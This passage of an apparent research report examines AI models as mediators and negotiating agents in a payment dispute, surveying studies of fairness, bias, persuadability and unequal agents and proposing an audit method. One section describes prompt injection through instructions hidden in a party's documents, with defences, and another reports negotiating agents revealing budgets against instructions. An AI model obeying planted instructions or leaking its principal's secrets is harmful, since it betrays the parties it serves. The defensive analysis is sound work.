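If person 1 gets item 1, person 2 gets item 2 and person 3 gets item 3, their scores are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45, and 55.1% of the human respondents chose this. But person 3 would still prefer item 1, which is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes that envy and leaves scores of 45, 40 and 50, which 12.7% of respondents chose. GPT-4o gave the equal-score answer 8% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

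The pattern was similar without money. In a problem with only one perfectly equal division, 32.6% of people chose it, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna then changed two of the problems so that every other division was much more unequal, and the models still ignored the equal one. They preferred divisions that were envy-free or that wasted little value.

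The models' explanations suggest a reason. The models tended to hand out items one at a time to people who valued them highly. This often produces a high total and sometimes an envy-free result, but rarely equal scores, which usually require looking at the whole division at once. In some explanations, the models also compared numbers incorrectly or misused the definition of a fairness standard.

GPT-4o and Claude seldom produced equal divisions themselves, but they often chose one from a menu. Hosseini and Khanna took five of the problems and offered the models four or five divisions for each, mostly the ones people had chosen most often. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it. The GPT-4o and Claude results are a reason for a mediator to have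 a solver generate the options. They also mean that whoever writes the menu has a lot of influence over the result.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of three of the same models on thousands of randomly generated problems. They compared the models with a solver that maximises the product of everyone's scores, which is the Nash solution with a baseline of zero. The main fairness measure was how close a division came to envy-freeness up to one item. The solver always scored 100%, while GPT-4o averaged 35%, Claude 36% and Gemini 17%. But the models achieved a higher total value, with 92% to 94% of the maximum compared with the solver's 86%.

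Because of this preference for a high total, a party that reports its own values could exploit the mediator just by exaggerating them. If one person attaches larger numbers to everything, the easiest way to raise the total is to give that person most of the items. The problems did not give everyone the same number of points, and the models' fairness scores fell as the differences grew. Adjusted Winner avoids these differences by giving each side exactly 100 points.

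Asking for a specific standard helped somewhat. Presenting the task as pure mathematics, without mentioning fairness or the division of goods, worked best. The fairness scores of GPT-4o and Gemini then stayed steady as the differences between people grew, though Claude still favoured a high total. But the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably made their results worse.

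These tests are weak evidence of how well today's models calculate, and the errors of 2024 matter less now that a model can write and run a solver. Nobody seems to have rerun Hosseini and Khanna's test on current models. In the closest recent study, *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) examined a different question. They told each model that it was one of four people sharing ten items, and asked whether it would accept its share or swap it for someone else's. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases.

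The newest model in the study, GPT-5.6-Terra, was much stricter than the people. Some shares met one of three standards weaker than envy-freeness, such as being worth at least a quarter of the total. When shown the whole division, people accepted 86% of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. It matched individual human answers 61% of the time, less often than Phi-4, a small open model.

Han and colleagues warn that a stricter rule is no safer. If no perfect division exists, a model that insists on one may reject a deal that everyone it represents would have accepted. The designer, whose fallback is $1,000, could lose a lot this way. But the models were judging their own shares, and a model might be more flexible as a neutral mediator.

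Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three other models and found that the standard of fairness depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with an equal fraction of the total or checked for envy. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they usually considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. An operator could therefore unintentionally change a mediator's standard of fairness by rewording an instruction, without any user noticing.

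### Solver, language model or hybrid

The three designs differ mainly in what they can prove and in how easily someone can find a mistake.

| Design | What it can prove | What happens to an error in the stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | The proposal follows the chosen rule, given the numbers entered | It changes the proposal in a way an auditor can calculate |
| Language model alone | Nothing, unless someone checks the proposal separately | It mixes with the model's own judgement, so its effect is hard to isolate |
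| Hybrid | The same as a solver, once the model has recorded the numbers | It passes into the calculation, but the party can correct the record first |

A solver cannot detect a wrongly recorded score or fallback. Suppose the designer talks at length about how much public credit means to her, and the model swaps two of her scores, recording 30 points for the fee and 50 for the credit. Adjusted Winner then offers her the credit and $5,714, and calculates that each side gets 67.1 points, which looks better for her than the 63.3 she would have had with the right scores. By her true scores, the offer is worth only 58.6 points.

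Reading the points back to her might not catch this, so the mediator should also test them by asking her to choose between two offers. For example, it could ask whether she would rather have the whole fee without credit, or credit without the fee. She would take the fee based on her true points, which contradicts the recorded ones.

A hybrid can also test how much a small error in its estimate of the designer's preferences would change the payment. If her score for the fee could be anywhere from 45 to 55, with the credit's score making up the difference, the payment ranges from $6,471 to $6,842. That range is narrow enough for the mediator to use the estimate. If it were several thousand dollars wide, the mediator should ask her more questions before proposing anything. A language model working alone could also produce several proposals, but they might differ because of randomness in its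 output as well as uncertainty about her preferences.

One program can find a proposal while another ensures that it meets a fairness standard. *FAIRFORMER* (Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty, 2026) trains a neural network to divide items that can't be split. A separate routine then moves items until the result is envy-free up to one item. On randomly generated values, the system reached 96–97% of the best possible Nash welfare, a measure based on the product of everyone's scores. The network provides a good starting division, but the routine guarantees fairness. A language model could suggest packages in the same way, as long as an ordinary program rejected any that failed the agreed standard.

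A proposed settlement in the designer's dispute is simple to check. The program adds up each side's points, confirms that the totals match and that neither side would prefer the other's share, then uses the ratios to look for any trade that would help both. It can run these checks whether the proposal came from a solver, a language model or the client's lawyer, but it can't detect whether the client reported its points honestly.

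Cookson and colleagues also propose a hybrid, in which the language model helps set up the problem. The model might detect that the design rights are worth little to the client without the editable files, so the two should count as one item. It might also detect a number that a party probably entered by mistake. In an earlier version of the study, *Don’t Try This at Home*, the solver outperformed the 2024 models on every measure, and the models got worse as the problems grew.

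In the designer's dispute, the language model can ask the questions and help decide what counts as an item, while the solver calculates the proposal and checks it against both fallbacks. The model can then explain to the designer in plain terms that she would receive $6,667 and public credit, and give up the rights to the design. If she objects, the mediator should find out whether it misunderstood her or whether she rejects the rule. It can correct a misunderstanding, but it shouldn't let either side revise its points just because that side dislikes the result, since the client could use the same freedom to work out the designer's points.

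## Testing whether advocacy, order or identity sways the mediator

If a language model mediates by reading the parties' statements, one side may gain by arguing better, writing more or speaking first, even if it reports its preferences accurately. Suppose the mediator bases its proposal on the legal merits and gives the designer a 50% chance of winning, so it proposes that she receive $5,000. If a more persuasive statement from the client's lawyer lowers the estimate to 40%, the proposal falls to $4,000.

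That may be fair if the lawyer found a real weakness in her claim. If the lawyer only made the same points more fluently, she has lost $1,000 because she couldn't afford a lawyer. The model might also respond to her gender, age or dialect. An operator can test for these effects by varying one thing at a time and checking whether the proposed payment changes.

### What a better advocate can gain

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested language models as judges. The test used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, which suggested that competent lawyers could support either side. Four AI models of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. There were 20 judge set-ups, each a model with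 a particular reasoning setting. The judge read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, then had to name the party that should win.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. Persuadability measures how far the results depart from half. It is the difference between two advocates' wins, divided by twice the number of cases. If one advocate beats another in 75 of 100 cases, the judge's persuadability for that pair is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25.

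Advocacy swayed the mediator to some extent in every set-up. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In the most unequal pair, it won 63% to about 90% of the time. The table gives results for eight of the set-ups.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's win rate, most unequal pair | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Decision changes after a one-sided argument | Same, when the model also sees its earlier decision |
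|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The last three columns for Gemini come from version 3.1, which replaced the original during the study.

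GPT-5-nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, is probably the worst judge in the table, even though it has the lowest persuadability. It changed most of its decisions when the order changed, and it usually sided with a one-sided argument. The better advocate seems to have had little effect on it because it failed to distinguish the better argument from the worse one. Choosing a model on low persuadability alone would therefore be a mistake. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have resisted for a better reason, since an argument for the other side rarely changed the decisions they reached from the facts.

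The stronger advocates succeeded partly because of the legal substance of their arguments. In one test, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against a copy of itself that had also seen a summary of the arguments made in the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. But the judge models also responded to something that people didn't notice, because they consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

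### Order, length and layout

Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the cases that paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model. Mistral Small leaned consistently against the party presented first, choosing it only 35% of the time. GPT-5-nano had the highest rate of changed decisions, even though it chose the first party 51% of the time. It favoured the first position in some cases and the second in others, so a test of its average lean would have missed the problem.

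Some decisions would have changed even if the order had stayed the same, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. When the researchers supplied no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree in up to about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so randomness could explain the 11% of its decisions that changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time. Its runs would disagree in at most about 6% of cases, so order probably caused most of the 18% that changed. This comparison is rough because adding arguments may make a model more or less consistent.

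*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no effect of order when five models compared pairs of identical answers to general questions and could declare a tie. This doesn't show that order is harmless when two parties say different things.

Layout had a much larger effect. Soumik gave the models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, which formats text with features such as headings and lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of choices for the formatted answer was 76 percentage points higher than its share for plain prose. The gap was 40 to 72 points for three other models and 10 points for GPT-4o. Two people who judged some of the same pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average.

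The effect of length depended on the model. When Soumik padded one answer to nearly three times its original length, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the longer version by 24 to 44 points, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Suttle and Lillis also found that the Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A long, neatly formatted letter from a client's lawyer could therefore help or hurt the client, depending on the mediator's model.

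A lawyer's letter can also cite impressive sources, which may sway a model. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of biases in models used as judges, lists bias towards authoritative references and towards majority opinion. The name of a party's role may matter too. *DRAssist* (2025), a prototype for assisting with disputes, tested several models on conflicts over internet domain names, and all of them tended to name the complainant as the stronger party.

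### Flattery and hidden instructions

Models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Suttle and Lillis measured something close to it by asking each judge for a decision without arguments and then presenting an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the new argument, and 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. The argument supported the other side in both versions, so the model was probably giving way to the user's disagreement.

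When two advocates are present, the mediator has no single user to please, but a private interview removes that protection. A confident client could praise the mediator, object to its first estimate and keep objecting until the estimate moved. The model that conducts the interviews therefore shouldn't also estimate the merits. A separate run can estimate them from both parties' records, without seeing the praise or objections.

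A party could also put instructions for the model in a contract or invoice it submits, perhaps in white type on a white page. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as text, and may not reliably tell them apart.

The operator needs several defences against instructions hidden in the parties' documents. It can convert every document to plain text and, unless the document is confidential, show both sides exactly what the model will read. One model can then extract facts such as dates and prices into fixed fields, with no power to propose terms or send messages. The part of the system that calculates the proposal receives only those fields. The operator should also plant harmless instructions in test documents and confirm they change nothing. These measures reduce the risk but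 don't remove it, since a false fact can still get into a field. If the system finds a hidden instruction in a real case, it should pause and call in a person, because the party may have used someone else's template without knowing what it contained.

### From judging to mediating

A judge has to pick a winner, but a mediator can propose any payment, so the share of verdicts that change doesn't show how much a mediator's proposed payments would change. If better advocacy lowers the designer's estimated chance of winning from 51% to 49%, a judge would change the verdict, but a payment based on the merits would fall by only $200. If it lowers the estimate from 90% to 60%, the verdict would stay the same, but the payment would fall by $3,000.

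The cases in the experiment were also unusually hard, and advocacy probably matters less when the answer is clear. But every judge model received the same neutral summary of the facts. In the designer's dispute, each side gives its own account of the brief and the work, so a skilled writer can influence more.

The risk depends on what the mediator does with the arguments. A model that estimates the legal merits does much the same job as the judges in the experiment. If the system splits the surplus by a fixed formula, eloquent arguments can't change the split itself, but they can still affect the fallbacks that the model records. Either party can reject a mediator's proposal, but this protects the designer less than it seems to, because she may take a biased estimate as reliable information about what a court would do.

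### Whether identity changes the result

In Albuquerque, minority claimants got less in mediation when the mediators were Anglo. The equivalent test for an AI mediator is to change only a party's stated identity. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a mediator's proposal. The study gave one parent in a Czech divorce a problem such as heavy drinking or violence, then asked four models to divide parenting time. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. Because the two parents' circumstances differed, the useful comparison is between each name and its neutral label.

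| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

The figures are the average share of time for the parent with the problem. Naming that parent Eve raised the share by about 14 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5, but by no more than four with the other models. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

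One of Haiku's results may be an error. It gave Eve 68% of the parenting time when she had been violent towards her partner, but gave Parent2 only 30% in the same situation. The two splits are nearly the reverse of each other, so the model may have assigned the smaller share to the wrong parent. This is hard to check because the researchers generally kept only the extracted numbers, so auditors should keep the full answers.

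The largest test of models as third parties is *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026). It used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. A model rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male and female for the writer and the other person. Changing one person's gender changed 5% to 19% of the verdicts, depending on which model judged the posts.

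Randomness explains some of those changes, but random changes should favour men and women equally, and 64% to 73% favoured women. After subtracting the changes that favoured men, the net effect was 1.7% to 5.2% of comparisons. Changing the other person's gender had a stronger effect than changing the writer's. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university. Three of the four models cleared him when the partner was a man and blamed him when the partner was a woman. The effect also appeared in conflicts between people who weren't couples. But each post gave only one side, whereas a mediator hears both.

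*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten newer models, including GPT-5.4. People described their own misconduct and asked for advice. In conflicts between couples, the models placed full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. In public conflicts, where the other person's gender was unstated, the gap was about 6 points.

This doesn't mean that a mediator would give women more money, since the models that Born and colleagues tested recommended lower salary targets for women. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) also found that models gave lower salary advice to women, and to refugees compared with expatriates. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 were statistically significant. When the same models took on these identities in a knowledge test, only two of 720 comparisons remained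 significant after correction for the number of tests. A good result on another task may not carry over to the payments a mediator proposes, so its operator has to test those payments too.

The evidence on ethnicity and age also conflicts. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares how often models' decisions in moral dilemmas went for and against people from five groups. DeepSeek-V3.2's decisions went against Hispanic people 16 percentage points more often than for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's net results ranged from 4 points against a group to 7 in favour, and Gemma-2-9B showed no difference. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) found that some models favoured older and male loan applicants, while others were nearly neutral. But in the experiments in *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025), AI agents were less willing to adopt the opinions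 of agents described as men or as White, even when the content was identical.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that no model rated pain as less severe for patients with Black or Hispanic names than for those with White male names. One model, gemma3, at first seemed to rate every minority patient's pain higher, but this was because it rated one White male name, Greg Baker, lower than all the others. The second White male name got ordinary ratings, so an audit should use at least two names for each group.

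Dialect may be harder to deal with because it is part of what a party writes. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) gave ten models sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse traits in tenants, neighbours and roommates than they did standard American English. That experiment measured associations between words, but *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions and found bias there too. Explicitly calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than writing in dialect did. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing affected answers about law, government benefits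 and salaries.

### An audit procedure

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models for judicial work, uses pairs of cases that differ only in a legally irrelevant attribute, such as gender or nationality. The operator of an AI mediator can use the same method, but should measure how much the mediator's proposed payment or share differs between the two cases.

The operator first collects disputes like those the service handles, with both sides' statements and evidence. Some should involve large differences in power. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) found that models' responses varied more across demographic groups when one character had power over the other, although it tested small, older models in role-play. The operator then runs each dispute in its original form and in the versions below, using the same model and instructions.

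| Test | What to change | What a shift suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The output varies at random |
| Order | Whose statement and documents come first | Position affects the terms |
| Labels | Which side is "Party A" and which is "Party B" | The model treats a label as information |
| Wording | One side's style, length and layout, keeping the same facts, evidence and concessions | Skilled writing earns a larger share |
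| Identity | One party's stated gender, ethnicity, age or dialect, then the other's | The terms depend on who the party is |

Each version should change only one thing, because if the operator reverses the order and the labels together, it can't tell which one mattered. For the wording test, someone who doesn't know the test's purpose should check that the rewritten statement contains the same facts. For example, "the client approved the work" and "the client seemed happy with the work" don't state the same fact. The operator should also rerun the whole process, including the interview, because a change in wording might affect the recorded fallback before the mediator calculates anything.

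Dividing each change in payment by the surplus makes different disputes comparable. If the designer's proposed payment falls from $3,500 to $3,300 when a lawyer rewrites the client's statement, the shift is $200, or 4% of the $5,000 surplus.

The number of disputes needed depends on how small a shift matters and how much the paired differences vary. Suppose the operator wants to detect an average shift of 2% of the surplus, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

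n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 2)² = 14² = 196 pairs

Each pair should come from a different dispute. Running the designer's case 196 times would measure the effect in her case precisely but reveal little about other cases. Detecting a shift of 1% would take four times as many pairs, or 784. An operator that runs four independent tests on an unbiased mediator has nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by four prevents most of these false alarms but raises the number of pairs needed for each test to about 280.

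### Reading a failure and repairing it

The operator should look at the range of plausible average shifts, not only at whether a result is statistically significant. With 196 pairs and the same standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the average. An observed average shift of 0.5% would be consistent with a true shift between −0.9% and 1.9%, which rules out a 2% shift. With only 20 pairs, the interval around the same average could be too wide to rule out a serious bias.

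Large shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out to an average near zero, as they did in GPT-5-nano's decisions. The operator should therefore report how many disputes had outcomes that moved by more than, say, 5% of the surplus, and compare that with how many moved as much when the same disputes were rerun unchanged.

If the wording test fails, the operator should compare what the mediator recorded in the two versions. A difference in the recorded facts suggests a fault in the interview or the extraction of evidence. If the records match but the payment changes, the fault is in the part that makes the proposal. An identity test can fail for a legitimate reason. Age may be relevant in a pension dispute, for example, so the operator should decide before the test which attributes ought to make no difference.

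Running both orders and combining the results has some experimental support. In Soumik's most successful fix, the model scored each answer on five criteria, reasoned step by step, and repeated the process with the order reversed. If the two runs disagreed, the result counted as a tie. Agreement with human choices rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant. Instead of declaring a tie, a mediator could average the payments it recommends under each order. But if one order gives $2,000 and the other $5,000, it should ask for more evidence or involve a person, because an average of $3,500 would hide how uncertain the model is.

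*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that finds groups of comparisons in which a model makes systematic errors, then adjusts the model's judgments. The method reduced known biases and improved accuracy on five datasets. But it handles choices between two options, and it can't correct a bias that leaves no recognisable pattern in its data. Applying it to a mediator that proposes payments would also require example cases with payments that people accept as correct, and such cases are hard to find.

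Letting the model reason for longer does not reliably fix the problem. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, large closed models were usually slightly less persuadable when they reasoned more, but several smaller models became more persuadable. Si and colleagues found that the gender gap persisted when models reasoned explicitly. Replacing names with neutral labels is easy and worth trying, although it leaves dialect and other clues in the text. Giving the model a standardised record removes more of these clues, but whoever writes the record could omit or soften a fact. The operator should repeat the whole audit after any fix, and whenever the model or its instructions change.

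Passing the audit shows that the mediator is consistent, within the precision of the tests. A program that proposed $1,200 in every version of the designer's dispute would pass, whether or not that amount was fair. The wording test also rewords each side's statement without adding facts. If the designer never mentions the message in which the client approved her work, every reworded version of her statement will omit it too.

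## When one side has the better negotiating agent

A mediator can pass every test for bias and still deliver a lopsided deal, because one party's negotiating agent may bargain better than the other's. Suppose the designer uses a free agent on her phone and the client pays for the best one available. The mediator relays their offers. The client's agent opens at $1,200 and raises its offer by $100 each round, while the designer's agent opens at $4,000 and comes down by $500 each round. After four rounds of concessions, the offers stand at $1,600 and $2,000, and the mediator proposes the midpoint, $1,800.

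If her agent had conceded as slowly as the client's, the midpoint would have been $2,600. Changing the parties' names or the order of their statements would not reveal the problem, because the mediator applied the same rule to both sides.

### An office market with two models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office chat platform without checking with anyone.

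The company ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one version was real, and participants learned which one after completing a survey about all four. The real version was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

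The table shows how people did with Opus compared with Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
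| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Each price difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. By these estimates, an Opus agent selling to a Haiku agent would get $5.13 more for an item than a Haiku agent selling to an Opus agent. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

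People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. But these averages can hide disagreement, because a deal rated unfair to the buyer and one rated unfair to the seller could average out to 4.

In another question, people ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. Chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.345), but with so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The survey therefore can't establish that people were unable to tell the difference, and even a satisfied party may have got a poor deal.

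The price results have limits too. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade small items with colleagues, and both models were Anthropic's. The company assigned models at random in only two of the four markets, but the price estimates use sales from all four. Anthropic also notes that the agents did not choose trading partners at random, so the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. The participants also probably did not urgently need the money from their sales.

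Participants couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain aggressively. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave it didn't pay less.

### Weak agents and leaked secrets

Simulations let researchers pair strong and weak models on purpose. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's knew the budget. The strong model was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. The researchers compared prices in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal.

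The weak buyers paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. The weak sellers received 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. A seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because its costs don't fall with the price. The designer is in the seller's position, though one experiment can't show that a weak agent always hurts sellers more.

Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Other agents paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told to avoid it. Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. A seller's agent might make the same mistake with a minimum price.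 If the designer tells her agent that she could accept $1,000, it may stop pushing for more once the offer is above that.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied what the agents knew. A supplier's agent knew its own cost, and a purchaser's agent knew the most it could pay. The researchers used two sets of prices, both with a surplus of 80. In some conditions, they also told the supplier's agent that the purchaser was in a hurry, that the purchaser had no other supplier, or that the purchaser had a particular maximum price.

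When the supplier's agent knew the maximum, it took up to 56% of the surplus with one set of prices and 68% with the other. Partial knowledge had less predictable effects. A vague hint of urgency slightly reduced the supplier's share with one set of prices and raised it with the other. Confirmed urgency and a lack of alternatives almost eliminated agreement with one set. Each condition had only three runs, so these patterns may not hold with more, but they suggest that if the designer's rent deadline leaked, she could lose the deal as well as part of the price.

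Other evidence suggests that agents often fail to benefit from such information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that bargained over several issues at once. Agents that were told what the other side wanted understood those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They often gave the other side something it valued without getting something they valued in return.

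### When the more capable model doesn't win

People with good alternatives and plenty of time usually hold out for more when they negotiate. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether four small OpenAI models would do the same when they bargained with copies of themselves over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers kept these limits fixed but changed the circumstances, for example by saying that the seller had to sell in a recession or that the buyer had several other houses to choose from.

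The prices the models negotiated mostly didn't reflect their leverage. With full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, including the one with a strong seller. GPT-4.1-nano's was at or near $235,000 in all six, including the one with a strong buyer. With o4-mini, a strong seller got a lower median price (about $226,300) than a weak one ($235,000). An agent like this would be risky for the designer, because it might hold out for more than her weak fallback seems to justify, or give in even though she had a free lawyer.

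Newer or larger models don't always get better results either. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scored buyers' agents on the money they saved, the concessions they won and whether they got the product they wanted. Across nine kinds of market, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 1.26 and the newer GPT-4o 1.25. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.38, clearly better than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.04. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models consistently got better prices than smaller ones. Size may therefore predict results within some model families, but it is a poor way to compare models from different companies.

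*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, helps explain the inconsistency. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer over a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect, and neither side would get anything without a deal. The table shows the buyer's share of the two sides' combined profit.

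| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 54% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max | 91% |

Among the OpenAI models, the more capable GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, partly by holding out longer when selling. But Qwen3-Max, the most capable Qwen model in the study, was a very weak seller, keeping only 21% of the profit against Gemini-3-Pro and 9% against a copy of itself. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences between roles among six models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but did poorly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles.

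Companies replace their models often, so these rankings will go out of date. The dependence on role is more likely to last, and it means an operator can't use general test scores to judge whether two agents are evenly matched. The operator has to test that pair, in those roles, on disputes like the ones it handles.

Opening offers matter too. When Ríos and colleagues had models bargain with copies of themselves, the first proposal strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A mediator might reduce this effect by collecting both opening offers before showing either, but the benefit may be small, since which side made the first offer hardly mattered in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

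In Liang and Xu's experiment, the setting that most affected the division of profit was how much value a deal lost with each round of delay, which any user could change in the agent's instructions. Each agent's instructions included both its own side's figure and the other side's. Buyers got much more when they were the more patient side, meaning that they lost less from delay. A user might therefore gain by instructing an agent to act more patiently than the user really is. For sellers who truly lost 30% of a deal's value each round, seven of the nine models earned the most when their instructions put the loss at only 10%.

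Telling an agent to appear patient could help a designer with rent due on Friday, but it works by misleading the other side about how long she can wait. If the mediator uses patience to calculate a proposal, the instruction amounts to misreporting. The client can give its own agent the same instruction, and can more easily withstand longer talks if the bluff fails.

### Remedies for unequal representation

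Giving both parties the same agent removes the gap in capability, and Project Deal offers some evidence that this helps. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, although the two groups of deals involved different items. But using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee an equal division, as the 91% share for Qwen buyers shows.

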